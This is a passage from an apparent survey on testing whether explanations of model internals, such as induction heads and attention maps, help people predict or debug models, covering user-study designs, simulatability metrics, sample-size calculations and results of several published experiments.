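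Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. They argue that people need explanations when nobody can fully write down what a system should do, but not for uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as uncertainty about a missile's position. Nobody can list every way in which a complex system might fail, and a notion like fairness may be too abstract to encode. In such cases, an explanation may help someone notice a problem that no existing score measures. On this view, an explanation works by changing what a person knows, so a score computed from the model alone can't show whether it has worked.

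Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe two links between a model and a person's understanding of it. The explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning, and its accuracy has to improve the person's understanding. They say that a large literature covers the first link, while the second is largely untested. For example, the indirect-object circuit's 87 per cent score measures how much of a behaviour 26 attention heads reproduce, not whether someone who has read about those heads would expect the model to make more mistakes when "Mary" appears twice.

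Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. An explanation can be true even if nobody understands it, so a defender of internal testing could reasonably object to human studies when the claim is that certain heads cause a behaviour. That objection doesn't apply when the claim is that an explanation allows engineers to predict a model, because that is a claim about engineers.

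### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. The examples for an induction head are illustrations.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example for an induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | people who know the job | the real task, or part of it | engineers correct wrong surnames in a model's letters |
| Human-grounded | often lay people | a simplified task | participants predict the model's next word |
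| Functionally grounded | nobody | none; researchers compute a score | researchers count the heads in the explanation |

An application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but it takes experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one a human produced for the same task. If a colleague's advice helps the engineers more than the account of the induction head does, the account may not be worth their time, even if it is accurate.

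A human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and lets researchers vary one thing at a time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect, for instance, that how well people understand an explanation depends on the number and form of its units. An experiment could test whether people predict the model's output better when the indirect-object circuit is described as seven kinds of head than when all 26 heads are listed.

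Functionally grounded evaluation needs no participants, but researchers have to choose a score to measure interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this method most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of explanation being scored. Small circuits may well be easier to understand than large ones, but unless someone has tested this, a researcher who uses size as the score is assuming it.

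Barez and colleagues propose a framework for mechanistic interpretability in which human interpretability is one of five dimensions, alongside attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity. They argue that no single dimension is enough. For the human one, they suggest four tasks:

- **Prediction:** participants read an explanation of a component and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.
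- **Identification:** participants see mistaken outputs and name the cause, while researchers record their accuracy and speed.
- **Intervention:** participants propose repairs, and researchers measure how many of them work.
- **Agreement:** several people describe the same component, and researchers measure how well the descriptions match.

For the agreement task, they suggest a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

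κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give the same label 80 per cent of the time and chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. High agreement shows that people read an explanation the same way, but they may all be wrong.

The framework still allows researchers to avoid human participants. For circuits, Barez and colleagues list two priorities under human interpretability: descriptions of the circuit, and the trade-off between its sparsity and the variance it explains. Researchers can compute that trade-off without recruiting anyone.

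### Measuring whether people can predict the model

The prediction task measures simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes both forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim used "counterfactual simulation" somewhat differently, for asking people what would have to change to produce a desired output.

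Colin and colleagues turn simulatability into a score. Their participants study K examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict its decisions on new examples:

Utility-K = P(correct prediction after K examples with explanations) / P(correct prediction after K examples without explanations)

A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, whether or not that output is the right answer. If participants with explanations are correct 75 per cent of the time and those without are correct 60 per cent of the time, Utility-K is 1.25. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Colin and colleagues test each participant after 5, 10 and 15 examples and combine the three scores by taking the area under the curve, so an explanation scores higher if it helps people early.

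Barez and colleagues subtract the two accuracies instead of dividing them, which gives 15 percentage points here. The choice can matter because if people are already correct 90 per cent of the time without explanations, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, however good the explanation is. Reporting both accuracies avoids the problem.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions that simulatability can be seen as a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model acting as a judge. An explanation that misdescribes the model should usually lead to wrong predictions. But a low simulatability score doesn't show whether the explanation was wrong or the readers failed to follow it.

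### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether an explanation is clear or trustworthy would be much easier. Doshi-Velez and Kim include a similar task at the human-grounded level, where people choose the better of two explanations. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of interpretability course notes, gives the example of showing users attention visualisations and asking whether they make sense. These questions measure plausibility, so a convincing false explanation can score well. *Week 10* distinguishes trust from utility and recommends measuring performance as well.

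In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with counterfactual simulation. Baer and colleagues asked participants five questions about the quality of explanations. The answers correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but they correlated at no more than 0.24 with how accurately participants predicted a simulated AI. The answers were fairly consistent with one another, but they mostly reflected something other than participants' ability to predict the AI.

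Ratings can still contain some information. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 61 non-experts to one of two interactive tools for learning about language models. The participants then took a knowledge test and rated their own understanding. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to know more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But the two groups' average ratings were almost the same, even though their test scores differed. One group rated itself 3.45 out of 5 and answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, while the other rated itself 3.30 and answered 67 per cent correctly. The study was too small to establish that the gap in knowledge was real, but it illustrates how ratings could help identify the better-informed people but fail to identify the better explanation.

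### A design for one induction head

Suppose a researcher wants to test an explanation of head H, an induction head in a small model. She writes two explanations of similar length and style that begin with the same sentence: "When a phrase comes up again, the model tends to continue it as it did before."

The true explanation continues: "Head H causes this. It finds where the current word appeared earlier and promotes the word that came next."

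The false explanation continues: "Other parts of the model cause this. Head H finds the subject of the sentence and promotes a verb that agrees with it."

She can call the first of these true only because ablation and patching have already supported it. The two explanations agree about the intact model but disagree about what happens when she ablates head H:

| Text so far | Choices | Intact model | H ablated, by the true explanation | H ablated, by the false explanation |
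|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stall sold fish and lemons. On Sundays people queued for fish and | lemons / chips | lemons | chips | lemons |
| The keys to the old cabinet | are / is | are | are | is |

In the first text, the model has to choose between continuing the phrase as before and completing a familiar British one. Without the induction head, it should complete the familiar phrase. In the second text, a model that had lost its ability to match verbs to subjects might choose a singular verb because of the nearby singular noun "cabinet".

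These entries are only what the explanations imply. To find the correct answers, the researcher generates several hundred such texts, runs each through the model with and without head H, and records which of the two words gets the higher probability each time. If the model has several induction heads, others may take over when one is missing, as the backup name movers did in the indirect-object circuit, so she may need to ablate them all and write the explanation about the group. She also has to choose one type of ablation in advance, since another type might give different answers.

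Next she picks 20 questions about the intact model and 20 about the ablated one. Ablation should change the answer to half of the questions about the ablated model, so that participants can't do well by always predicting a change or never predicting one. Similarly, Hase and Bansal include equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that people can't do well by giving the right answer instead of predicting the model's.

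The researcher must not drop a text because the true explanation gives the wrong answer for it, as that would guarantee the result. Instead, she can answer the 20 ablation questions herself by applying the explanation mechanically. If she gets 17 right, a participant who followed the explanation perfectly would score 85 per cent. A group average of 65 per cent would then be due partly to errors in the explanation and partly to a failure to convey it.

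She randomly assigns each participant to read the true explanation, the false one or none. Everyone first sees the same ten examples of the intact model's choices, but none of the ablated model's. They then answer all 40 questions without feedback. Hase and Bansal also require an answer to every question, because an explanation that covers only a few cases would look excellent if people could skip the rest.

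Colin and colleagues hide the explanations during the test. Their explanations are heat maps of individual images, which could reveal the model's answer, like the highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. A single text about head H can't reveal the answers to particular questions, so participants can keep it on screen. The test then measures whether they can use the explanation rather than remember it.

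### Why the study needs ablation and a false explanation

Both explanations open with the same sentence, and a participant could answer the questions about the intact model from that sentence alone. The questions about the ablated model test whether she also knows which component is responsible.

But they don't do so on their own. A participant who knows only that the model repeats phrases might reason that removing a component will probably stop the repetition and leave ordinary grammar intact. She would then answer "chips" and "are", the same answers the true explanation implies. If the study had only two groups, her success would count in favour of the mechanistic explanation. Readers of the false explanation see the same opening sentence, so they could make the same guess. If they do as well as readers of the true one, the statement about head H didn't help participants predict the model's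 answers.

The test also needs the group without an explanation, because people who believe the false explanation may score well below 50 per cent on the ablation questions if it points them to the wrong answers. Readers of the true explanation could then outscore them while doing no better than chance. They have to outscore both groups before the researcher can say that the true explanation's account of the head helped.

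Colin and colleagues used another kind of control, showing one group heat maps that marked visually striking parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier. This tests whether people simply pay more attention when they get any explanation. Baer and colleagues instead varied the accuracy of their explanations. They moved the highlighted region away from the correct place while keeping the colours, smoothness and general appearance of the heat maps the same.

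Even a clear success would show only that people had learned what head H causes, not how. To test the steps, the researcher would need interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. For the two versions of the induction mechanism, she could cut the earlier head's connection to the induction head's keys, then its connection to the queries, and ask participants which cut will stop the repetition. She could also ask them to describe the mechanism in their own words, since some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted accurately but described the wrong rule.

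### How many participants

Suppose that people without an explanation guess, and so get 50 per cent of the ablation questions right, while readers of the true explanation get 65 per cent. The researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large with the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent answers she needs in each group:

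n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. But 20 answers from one person are not independent, because someone who has understood the explanation will tend to get many of them right. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, the researcher must multiply the total by

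1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

This gives about 484 answers, or 25 people in each group once she rounds up. The whole study would need 75 people.

Asking more questions would barely reduce the number of participants, since she would still need 21 people in each group with 40 ablation questions per person. The correlation matters much more, and 0.1 may be too low. Among Baer and colleagues' participants with fully correct explanations, some predicted well while others stayed near chance. Their scores on 20 questions had a mean of 69 per cent and a standard deviation of 23.7 points, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.22. With that correlation, the induction study would need 44 people in each group. Baer and colleagues planned for 50. The researcher also needs the true explanation to beat the false one, so her chance of complete success is lower than 80 per cent unless she recruits more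 people.

Such a study can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for a session of five to eight minutes and estimated that testing one explanation method costs about $50 per scenario. Testing explanations of model components can take longer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at images that strongly activated a unit of a sparse autoencoder, wrote down what it responded to, and then predicted its activity on other images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two units, which makes it hard to test every component this way.

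Researchers therefore sometimes use substitutes for human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes prediction tests with both people and language models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes algorithmic agents that stand in for users, and compares their performance with people's in three use cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard requires such a comparison before a substitute can replace people. A language model might also know about induction heads from its training data, and could then answer the questions without learning anything from the explanation.

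### Skill, interface and choice of questions

One objection to such studies is that if one group happened to contain better puzzle-solvers, it would score higher whatever it had read. Random assignment gives every group the same chance of this advantage, but groups in a small study can still differ by luck. In Lincroft and colleagues' experiment, one group was about two-thirds of a standard deviation more interested in learning about AI. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking everyone a few questions about the intact model before they read anything, and adjusting for those scores.

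Researchers should also be careful about excluding participants. Lincroft and colleagues left out six, mostly for repeating the entry survey until they qualified. When they included these six, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.22 to 0.54 questions out of 13. Baer and colleagues gave their comprehension check before assigning anyone to a group, so that failures could not depend on which explanation a person had seen.

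Participants' expertise also limits what a study can show, and random assignment can't fix this. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and opaque to experts in another field, or the reverse. A study with lay people therefore gives only weak evidence about engineers, and a researcher who wants to support a claim about engineers has to recruit some.

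The interface can also distort the result. Lincroft and colleagues compared two tools that differed in both content and presentation, and users of one tool said they had struggled with its interface rather than with the material. In the induction study, all the groups use the same screen, so a confusing layout can't favour one of them directly. It could still pull everyone's scores towards 50 per cent and hide a real benefit. To check for this, the researcher can give a small extra group explicit instructions for choosing the answers. If that group can't follow the instructions, the screen or the wording of the questions is probably at fault.

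The choice of questions may be the hardest of these problems to notice. One question in Lincroft and colleagues' test had answers that all mentioned the model's "weights", a word that participants could learn from only one of the tools. That question accounted for a quarter of the gap between the groups. The induction study should avoid words such as "token" unless every group has learned them, and draw its texts at random by a rule fixed in advance.

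The analysis must also account for differences between questions. Lincroft and colleagues used a statistical model in which people vary in skill and questions vary in difficulty, so that the result would apply beyond their 13 questions. A stricter version would also let the benefit of an explanation vary between questions. The sample-size calculation above ignores that variation, so a result from 20 questions could still depend on a few of them. The researcher has also chosen texts in which ablation often changes the answer, which is probably much rarer in ordinary writing. A score of 65 per cent therefore doesn't show how often readers would predict the model correctly in everyday use.

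## What participants learn from explanations of model internals

Most experiments in which people use an explanation to predict a model's behavior have tested heat maps, which mark the parts of an image or text that supposedly mattered to the output. Few have tested explanations of what a component does. But some heat maps are made directly from attention weights, so they are a reasonable place to start.

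### Predicting a model from its attention map

Several of these experiments used visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What room is this?", and gives a short answer. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict either whether the model would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

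After each practice item, some groups of workers learned what the model had done. Some groups saw one of three explanations: an attention map over the image and the words of the question, a heat map from a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers.

Feedback helped a lot. Without it, workers correctly predicted the model's success or failure 62.7 per cent of the time, not much better than the 58.3 per cent they would have scored by always answering "correct". Feedback added 13 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from 21.3 to 51.1 per cent for workers who had to predict the exact answer. None of the explanations made a significant difference, with or without feedback. The workers were spread over two tasks and many conditions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large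 as that of feedback.

The workers who received feedback had learned the model's habits, such as often answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. They learned these without any information about the model's internals, which sets a demanding standard for mechanistic explanations. If people learn more from 50 examples of a model's behaviour than from an account of its attention heads, the account isn't the best way to help them predict that behaviour. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

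*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an attention map helps people predict if a transformer will answer a question about an image correctly. The map averaged the attention weights of all the heads in the model's last layer. People predicted correctly 57.2 per cent of the time without the map and 56.9 per cent with it. The map may not have helped because people tended to expect a correct answer when it highlighted the part of the image relevant to the question.

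Ray and colleagues then checked whether this rule was sensible by comparing the model's maps with records of where people had looked when answering the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so a relevant-looking map was almost no evidence of a correct answer. In one example, the model attends to a dump truck but calls it a pickup. The map may be accurate in such a case, because it shows only where the heads read, and the model went wrong in what they did with the information.

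To warn people about such cases, Ray and colleagues added "error maps", which highlight regions that the model is likely to misinterpret. They report that these maps, combined with better-chosen attention maps, improved people's predictions by about 30 per cent. The error maps come from a second network trained to predict when the first would fail. They could therefore help people even if they poorly explained how the first network reached its answer, much as the highlighted punctuation could help users in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they were studying helpfulness rather than faithfulness.

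*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations did help people predict how accurate a model's answers would be, especially when the model was wrong. Participants' ratings of the explanations also correlated strongly with their prediction accuracy, unlike the ratings Hase and Bansal collected. But the explanations took several forms at once, so the benefit can't be credited to attention maps alone.

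All three experiments tested the claim that a person who reads the explanation can predict the model's output. Most tested a weak version of it, because people can often guess whether a model will succeed just by judging how hard the question is. The experiments also provide little evidence about any particular attention head. An average over every head in a layer could look uninformative even if one of those heads had a clear and important role.

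### Asking people whether the highlights helped

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a type for each article, along with its estimated probability of being right. In three conditions, the interface also highlighted words in the abstract according to the attention weights in the model's final layer, again averaged over heads. The highlighting used background colour, the darkness of the text or a bar under each word. In a fourth condition, the experts saw plain text.

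After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlights and the probability were on a scale from 1 to 5. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, whereas the highlights averaged about 3 at best. For systematic reviews, highlights shown as background colour averaged 2.58 and those shown as bars averaged 1.75. Both displays used weights from the same model, so the difference probably reflects how people like to see information rather than what the model did.

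The experts also filled in a standard questionnaire about workload. On average, they rated their performance highest and their frustration lowest without highlights, though Carvallo and colleagues point out that the experts were used to the plain interface. Carvallo and colleagues report what the experts thought of the highlights, but not whether they sorted more articles correctly with them, so the study comes close to testing whether an explanation helps someone do a job but doesn't quite do so. Five doctors are also a small sample, however many articles they read.

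Trust is another common measure. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments restricted to tasks where attention is faithful, so unfaithful maps can't be the reason for a poor result. Explanations based on attention still did not increase people's trust in the models, while some other kinds of explanation did.

This result is hard to interpret because none of the five claims that an explanation of a head can contain is about trust. An accurate explanation of a bad model should reduce people's trust in it, so we would need to know whether people trusted the models more when trust was warranted and less when it wasn't.

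### Where heat maps help and where they don't

The largest of these experiments on heat maps had more mixed results. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to predict the decisions of three image classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For each classifier, the researchers tested six heat-map methods, with about 30 participants per method, and included comparison groups that saw either no heat maps or irrelevant ones. The methods estimate which pixels mattered to the output, and none displays attention weights.

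The table gives participants' average accuracy over three rounds of testing. The utility score is their accuracy with heat maps divided by their accuracy without them.

| Classifier | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with the best method | Utility scores of the six methods | Methods significantly better than no heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 1.06 to 1.34 | 3 |
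| Leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.05 to 1.13 | 3 |
| Foxes | 60% | 60% | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0 |

This is good evidence that explanations can improve simulatability. On the husky task, people who saw irrelevant heat maps did slightly worse than people who saw none, so the benefit didn't come just from having something extra to look at. But Grad-CAM had the highest score of the six methods with huskies and the lowest with foxes, so validating a method on one task doesn't show that it helps in general.

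Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why the heat maps might have failed with foxes. The first was that the fox maps were less faithful to the classifier than the maps in the other two tasks. They tested this by deleting pixels in order of their importance on each map and measuring how quickly the classifier's score fell. The fox maps weren't noticeably less faithful by this measure. Across all three tasks, more faithful methods were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. The second possible reason was that the fox maps were too complicated, but their complexity didn't explain the failure either.

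Colin and colleagues favour a third explanation, that a heat map shows which part of an image the classifier used but not which feature of that part mattered. If a classifier relies on snow, a highlighted patch of snow is enough to show this. But if the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their shape, width or colour. In support of this explanation, they found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes. However, they compared only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

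This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between an internal metric and human understanding, and the two did not agree. Researchers therefore can't use a good deletion score as a substitute for testing whether people understand the explanation. I don't think the result shows that faithfulness is unimportant. The deletion score has the familiar weakness of depending on what replaces the deleted pixels, just as a circuit's score depends on the type of ablation. A map can also be right about which pixels mattered but omit what a reader needs to know.

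### Recognising what a unit responds to

Heat maps explain individual decisions. Mechanistic interpretability also involves describing components, so a more relevant experiment would test whether people can tell what a component responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this for individual units in nine image classifiers. A unit here is one channel in a layer, and its activity depends on the image's content.

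In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that activated a unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. To help, the screen also showed nine example images that activated the unit strongly on one side and nine that activated it weakly on the other. Some participants saw ordinary photographs as examples, while others saw feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit strongly or weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units, with 30 people for each unit. They kept about 76,000 responses after checking for inattention and repeat participation.

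With photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for each of the nine models. Synthetic images helped less for every model, even though researchers designed them to reveal what a unit detects.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger models were no easier to understand than smaller ones. They had wondered whether larger models would be easier, since a model with more units might not need to make one unit respond to several unrelated things. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. All of these models are very small by current standards, so the study is weak evidence about what happens at much larger scales.

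The 80 per cent figure also depends on an easy test, in which participants chose between one of the most activating images in a very large collection and one of the least activating. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images. When participants had photographs as examples, their accuracy fell sharply even with images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic examples, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tests.

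Of the five claims, this study tests whether a description captures what a component responds to, though here the "description" was whatever idea participants formed from the pictures. It doesn't test whether the unit affects the model's output. It also includes no attention heads. Two of the nine models were vision transformers, but Zimmermann and colleagues took units only from those models' feedforward layers (MLPs).

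The drop in accuracy is still a warning for anyone who labels attention heads. Researchers often base a label on the examples where a component is most active. The label can fit all of those examples and still poorly describe what the component does the rest of the time. Researchers could test this for a head by showing people a few texts with its strongest attention marked, then asking them to choose where it attends most in a new text. The test would need to include texts with moderate attention as well as texts with extreme attention.

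### Labelling every head in GPT-2 small

The most thorough attempt to label heads by eye covered all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention output to describe that output as a sum of features. Each feature's vector has a separate block of numbers for each of the layer's 12 heads, and the researchers measured how much a head writes a feature by the norm of that head's block. For each head, an annotator then looked for a common theme among the ten features that the head writes most strongly.

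The heads' themes ranged from simple to quite abstract. Heads in the first four layers mostly dealt with single words and short phrases. Later heads had themes such as reasoning and justification, or copying a preposition from earlier in the text. The annotator judged all ten features to be related for 14 heads. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, and 4 seemed to have exactly two themes. The researchers estimate that over 90 per cent of the heads do more than one job.

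They first checked the labels against heads that other researchers had already identified. The annotator mostly didn't know which heads these were, so the comparison was close to a blind test. The labels matched fairly well. All ten features of one known induction head were induction features, and eight of the ten features of another head fit its known role of detecting duplicate tokens. But in layers 5 and 6, the features revealed only two of the three known induction heads, and some heads in the indirect-object circuit showed no sign of their role there. The researchers suggest that those heads mainly do something else, in which case a general label and a circuit-specific one could both be correct.

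Agreement with earlier findings about known heads can't confirm the new labels. Heads that researchers found early may also be unusually easy to recognise, so the success rate could be higher for them than for the rest.

The second check used a label to make a prediction, then tested it inside the model. One head in layer 10 had features for copying numbers and for completing web addresses. The researchers removed each head in that layer in turn, and removing this one reduced performance on both tasks far more than removing the others did.

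The features of two induction heads in layer 5 suggested that one responds mainly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while the other needs only one match. The researchers altered passages with long matches so that only one token matched. The first head's score for induction behaviour fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while the second's stayed at about 0.45.

I think this shows that human readers are useful at this stage for suggesting what to test. Someone noticed a pattern that suggested a specific difference between two heads, and without that observation nobody would have known to run the intervention. The evidence for the label comes from the intervention, which could easily have shown no difference.

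A single annotator can't establish that other people would see the same themes. One head had ten features that each tracked the general subject of a text, but the subjects were unrelated. The annotator classed the head as doing several jobs, but the researchers say it could just as plausibly be a single-purpose "context" head. So the count of 14 depends partly on how broad a theme the annotator was willing to accept. A second annotator working independently would show how much.

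Mixing in some unmarked sets of ten features chosen at random from different heads would also help. People are good at finding connections, and an annotator who found themes in many of the random sets would have less reason to trust the themes in the real ones. Even then, the researchers recognise that while ten unrelated features are a good sign that a head does several things, ten related ones are only weak evidence that it does one, because its eleventh feature might be about something else.

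### Teaching people how a transformer works

Some experiments have tested whether non-experts can learn about model internals. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) describes a browser tool of the same name that runs GPT-2 small and displays each stage of the computation, including the attention pattern of every head. Users can type their own text and see how the prediction changes.

The designers randomly assigned people with little knowledge of generative AI to study the tool, a blog post or a video. Ninety of them, balanced across the three groups, then took a seven-question quiz. Users of the tool answered 73.3 per cent correctly, significantly more than either other group. On the two questions about attention, their advantage was only marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.056 against each group. People who watched the video scored lower than users of the tool but rated their own understanding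 about as highly.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the designers tested only for differences in the tool's favour, which makes it easier to reach significance. Second, they excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, some for failing questions about the material they had been assigned. If one format was more likely to lose weaker learners' attention, the remaining groups were no longer comparable, despite the random assignment.

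The quiz covered general topics, such as what queries, keys and values do and why a model has several heads. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing what any particular head in GPT-2 does.

PatchLens, a tool built by Lincroft and colleagues, goes further by letting people intervene. It offers two techniques. The logit lens converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as though it were the final one, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. In activation patching, users drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. For example, a user can take a vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and drop it into "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the position and layer are right, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The model in this example has 70 billion parameters and runs on a remote server.

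Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. Of the 61 non-experts in the analysis, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Prompts written from scratch | 78 | 1 |
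| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who complained of jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so it includes zero. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. Lincroft and colleagues rightly conclude that they found neither a difference nor evidence that the two tools teach equally well, but they ruled out any large advantage for PatchLens. Nobody took the test beforehand, so it's unclear how much either group learned.

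The difference in what people did with the tools is much clearer, but it may partly reflect the tools' designs. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest trying one's own. Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example, and nine of its users never ran another. The participants who wrote prompts also stayed close to what the lessons had shown them. One lesson uses a prompt about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned before to show that the model has no access to earlier conversations. Three people adapted this prompt, for example by asking about a favourite kind of pet. These were sensible small experiments, though the idea came from the lesson.

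An earlier workshop suggests that non-experts have trouble generalizing from what they find. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they struggled to say whether it would hold for other prompts. One tried an analogy ending in "pilot" and saw "steward" appear in the logit lens output for the model's middle layers, but was unsure what to conclude about the model in general. PatchLens doesn't remove this difficulty, because it patches one layer and one position in one pair of prompts. Researchers usually repeat a patch over many layers, positions and prompts before they say what a component does.

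Neither of these experiments tests any of the five claims about a head. The 13 questions in the second experiment covered topics such as next-token prediction, the context window and the difference between a confident answer and a correct one. None asked which part of a model caused an output, which is what patching is supposed to reveal. PatchLens also patches the whole residual stream at one position, so its users never saw what a single attention head contributed. A clear advantage for PatchLens would have shown that it was a good teaching tool, but not whether an explanation of a head was true.

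### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have given participants a circuit-level explanation of attention heads, asked them to predict the model's behavior, and compared their predictions with internal metrics for the same circuit. Lincroft and colleagues say that research on how users respond to interpretability tools has concentrated on methods that score the importance of inputs, and hasn't addressed whether non-experts can engage productively with mechanistic explanations. It is also unknown whether engineers or interpretability researchers would do better than non-experts.

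The indirect-object circuit would be a good subject because the full version and the cruder one, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, lead to different expectations about damage, even though the usual faithfulness score gives no reason to prefer the full version. Someone who has read only about the cruder circuit should expect the model to lose most of its preference for "Mary" when the name movers are removed, while someone who knows about the backup heads should expect it to keep most of that preference.

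An experiment could give each of two groups one version of the explanation and ask them to predict the model's answers after various ablations. Researchers can already test which version predicts better by running the ablations themselves, but the experiment would show whether readers can keep track of the extra heads well enough to benefit from them. If readers of the full version did no better, its additional detail would still be true, but researchers would have to present it more clearly before claiming that it helps people predict the model.

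## Whether explanations help people do real tasks

An engineer may be able to predict that a model will put the wrong surname in a letter without knowing how to stop it. An application-grounded test gives people a job, such as finding or repairing a fault, and counts how often they succeed. For repairs, Barez and colleagues define the benefit of an explanation as its debugging utility:

debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

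If engineers fix 14 of 20 errors with an explanation of an induction head and 9 of 20 without the explanation, its utility is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25.

A positive result shows that the explanation contained information people could use, but doesn't prove that every step in it is true. Suppose the explanation is right that the head copies a surname from earlier in the letter, but mixes up the two versions of the induction mechanism. The engineer will still look for the stray surname, delete it and get a correct letter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, says that low-confidence techniques are probably good enough for debugging, because their purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but that deciding whether to release a model requires much more certainty.

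People with an explanation may also succeed for reasons unrelated to its content. They may spend longer on the task because they have more to read. A tool that displays attention may also let them run their own prompts, and they may find the fault that way. If they can read the model's training examples, they may find the answer there. If the people with the explanation are interpretability researchers and the others are not, expertise could account for the whole difference in performance.

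### Spotting a fault that nobody has mentioned

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled test of whether explanations help people find faults in a model. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the answer but has no real connection to it. For example, if every X-ray from one age group carries the same hospital tag, a model may learn to predict age from the tag instead of the bones.

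Adebayo and colleagues created such faults on purpose by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals.

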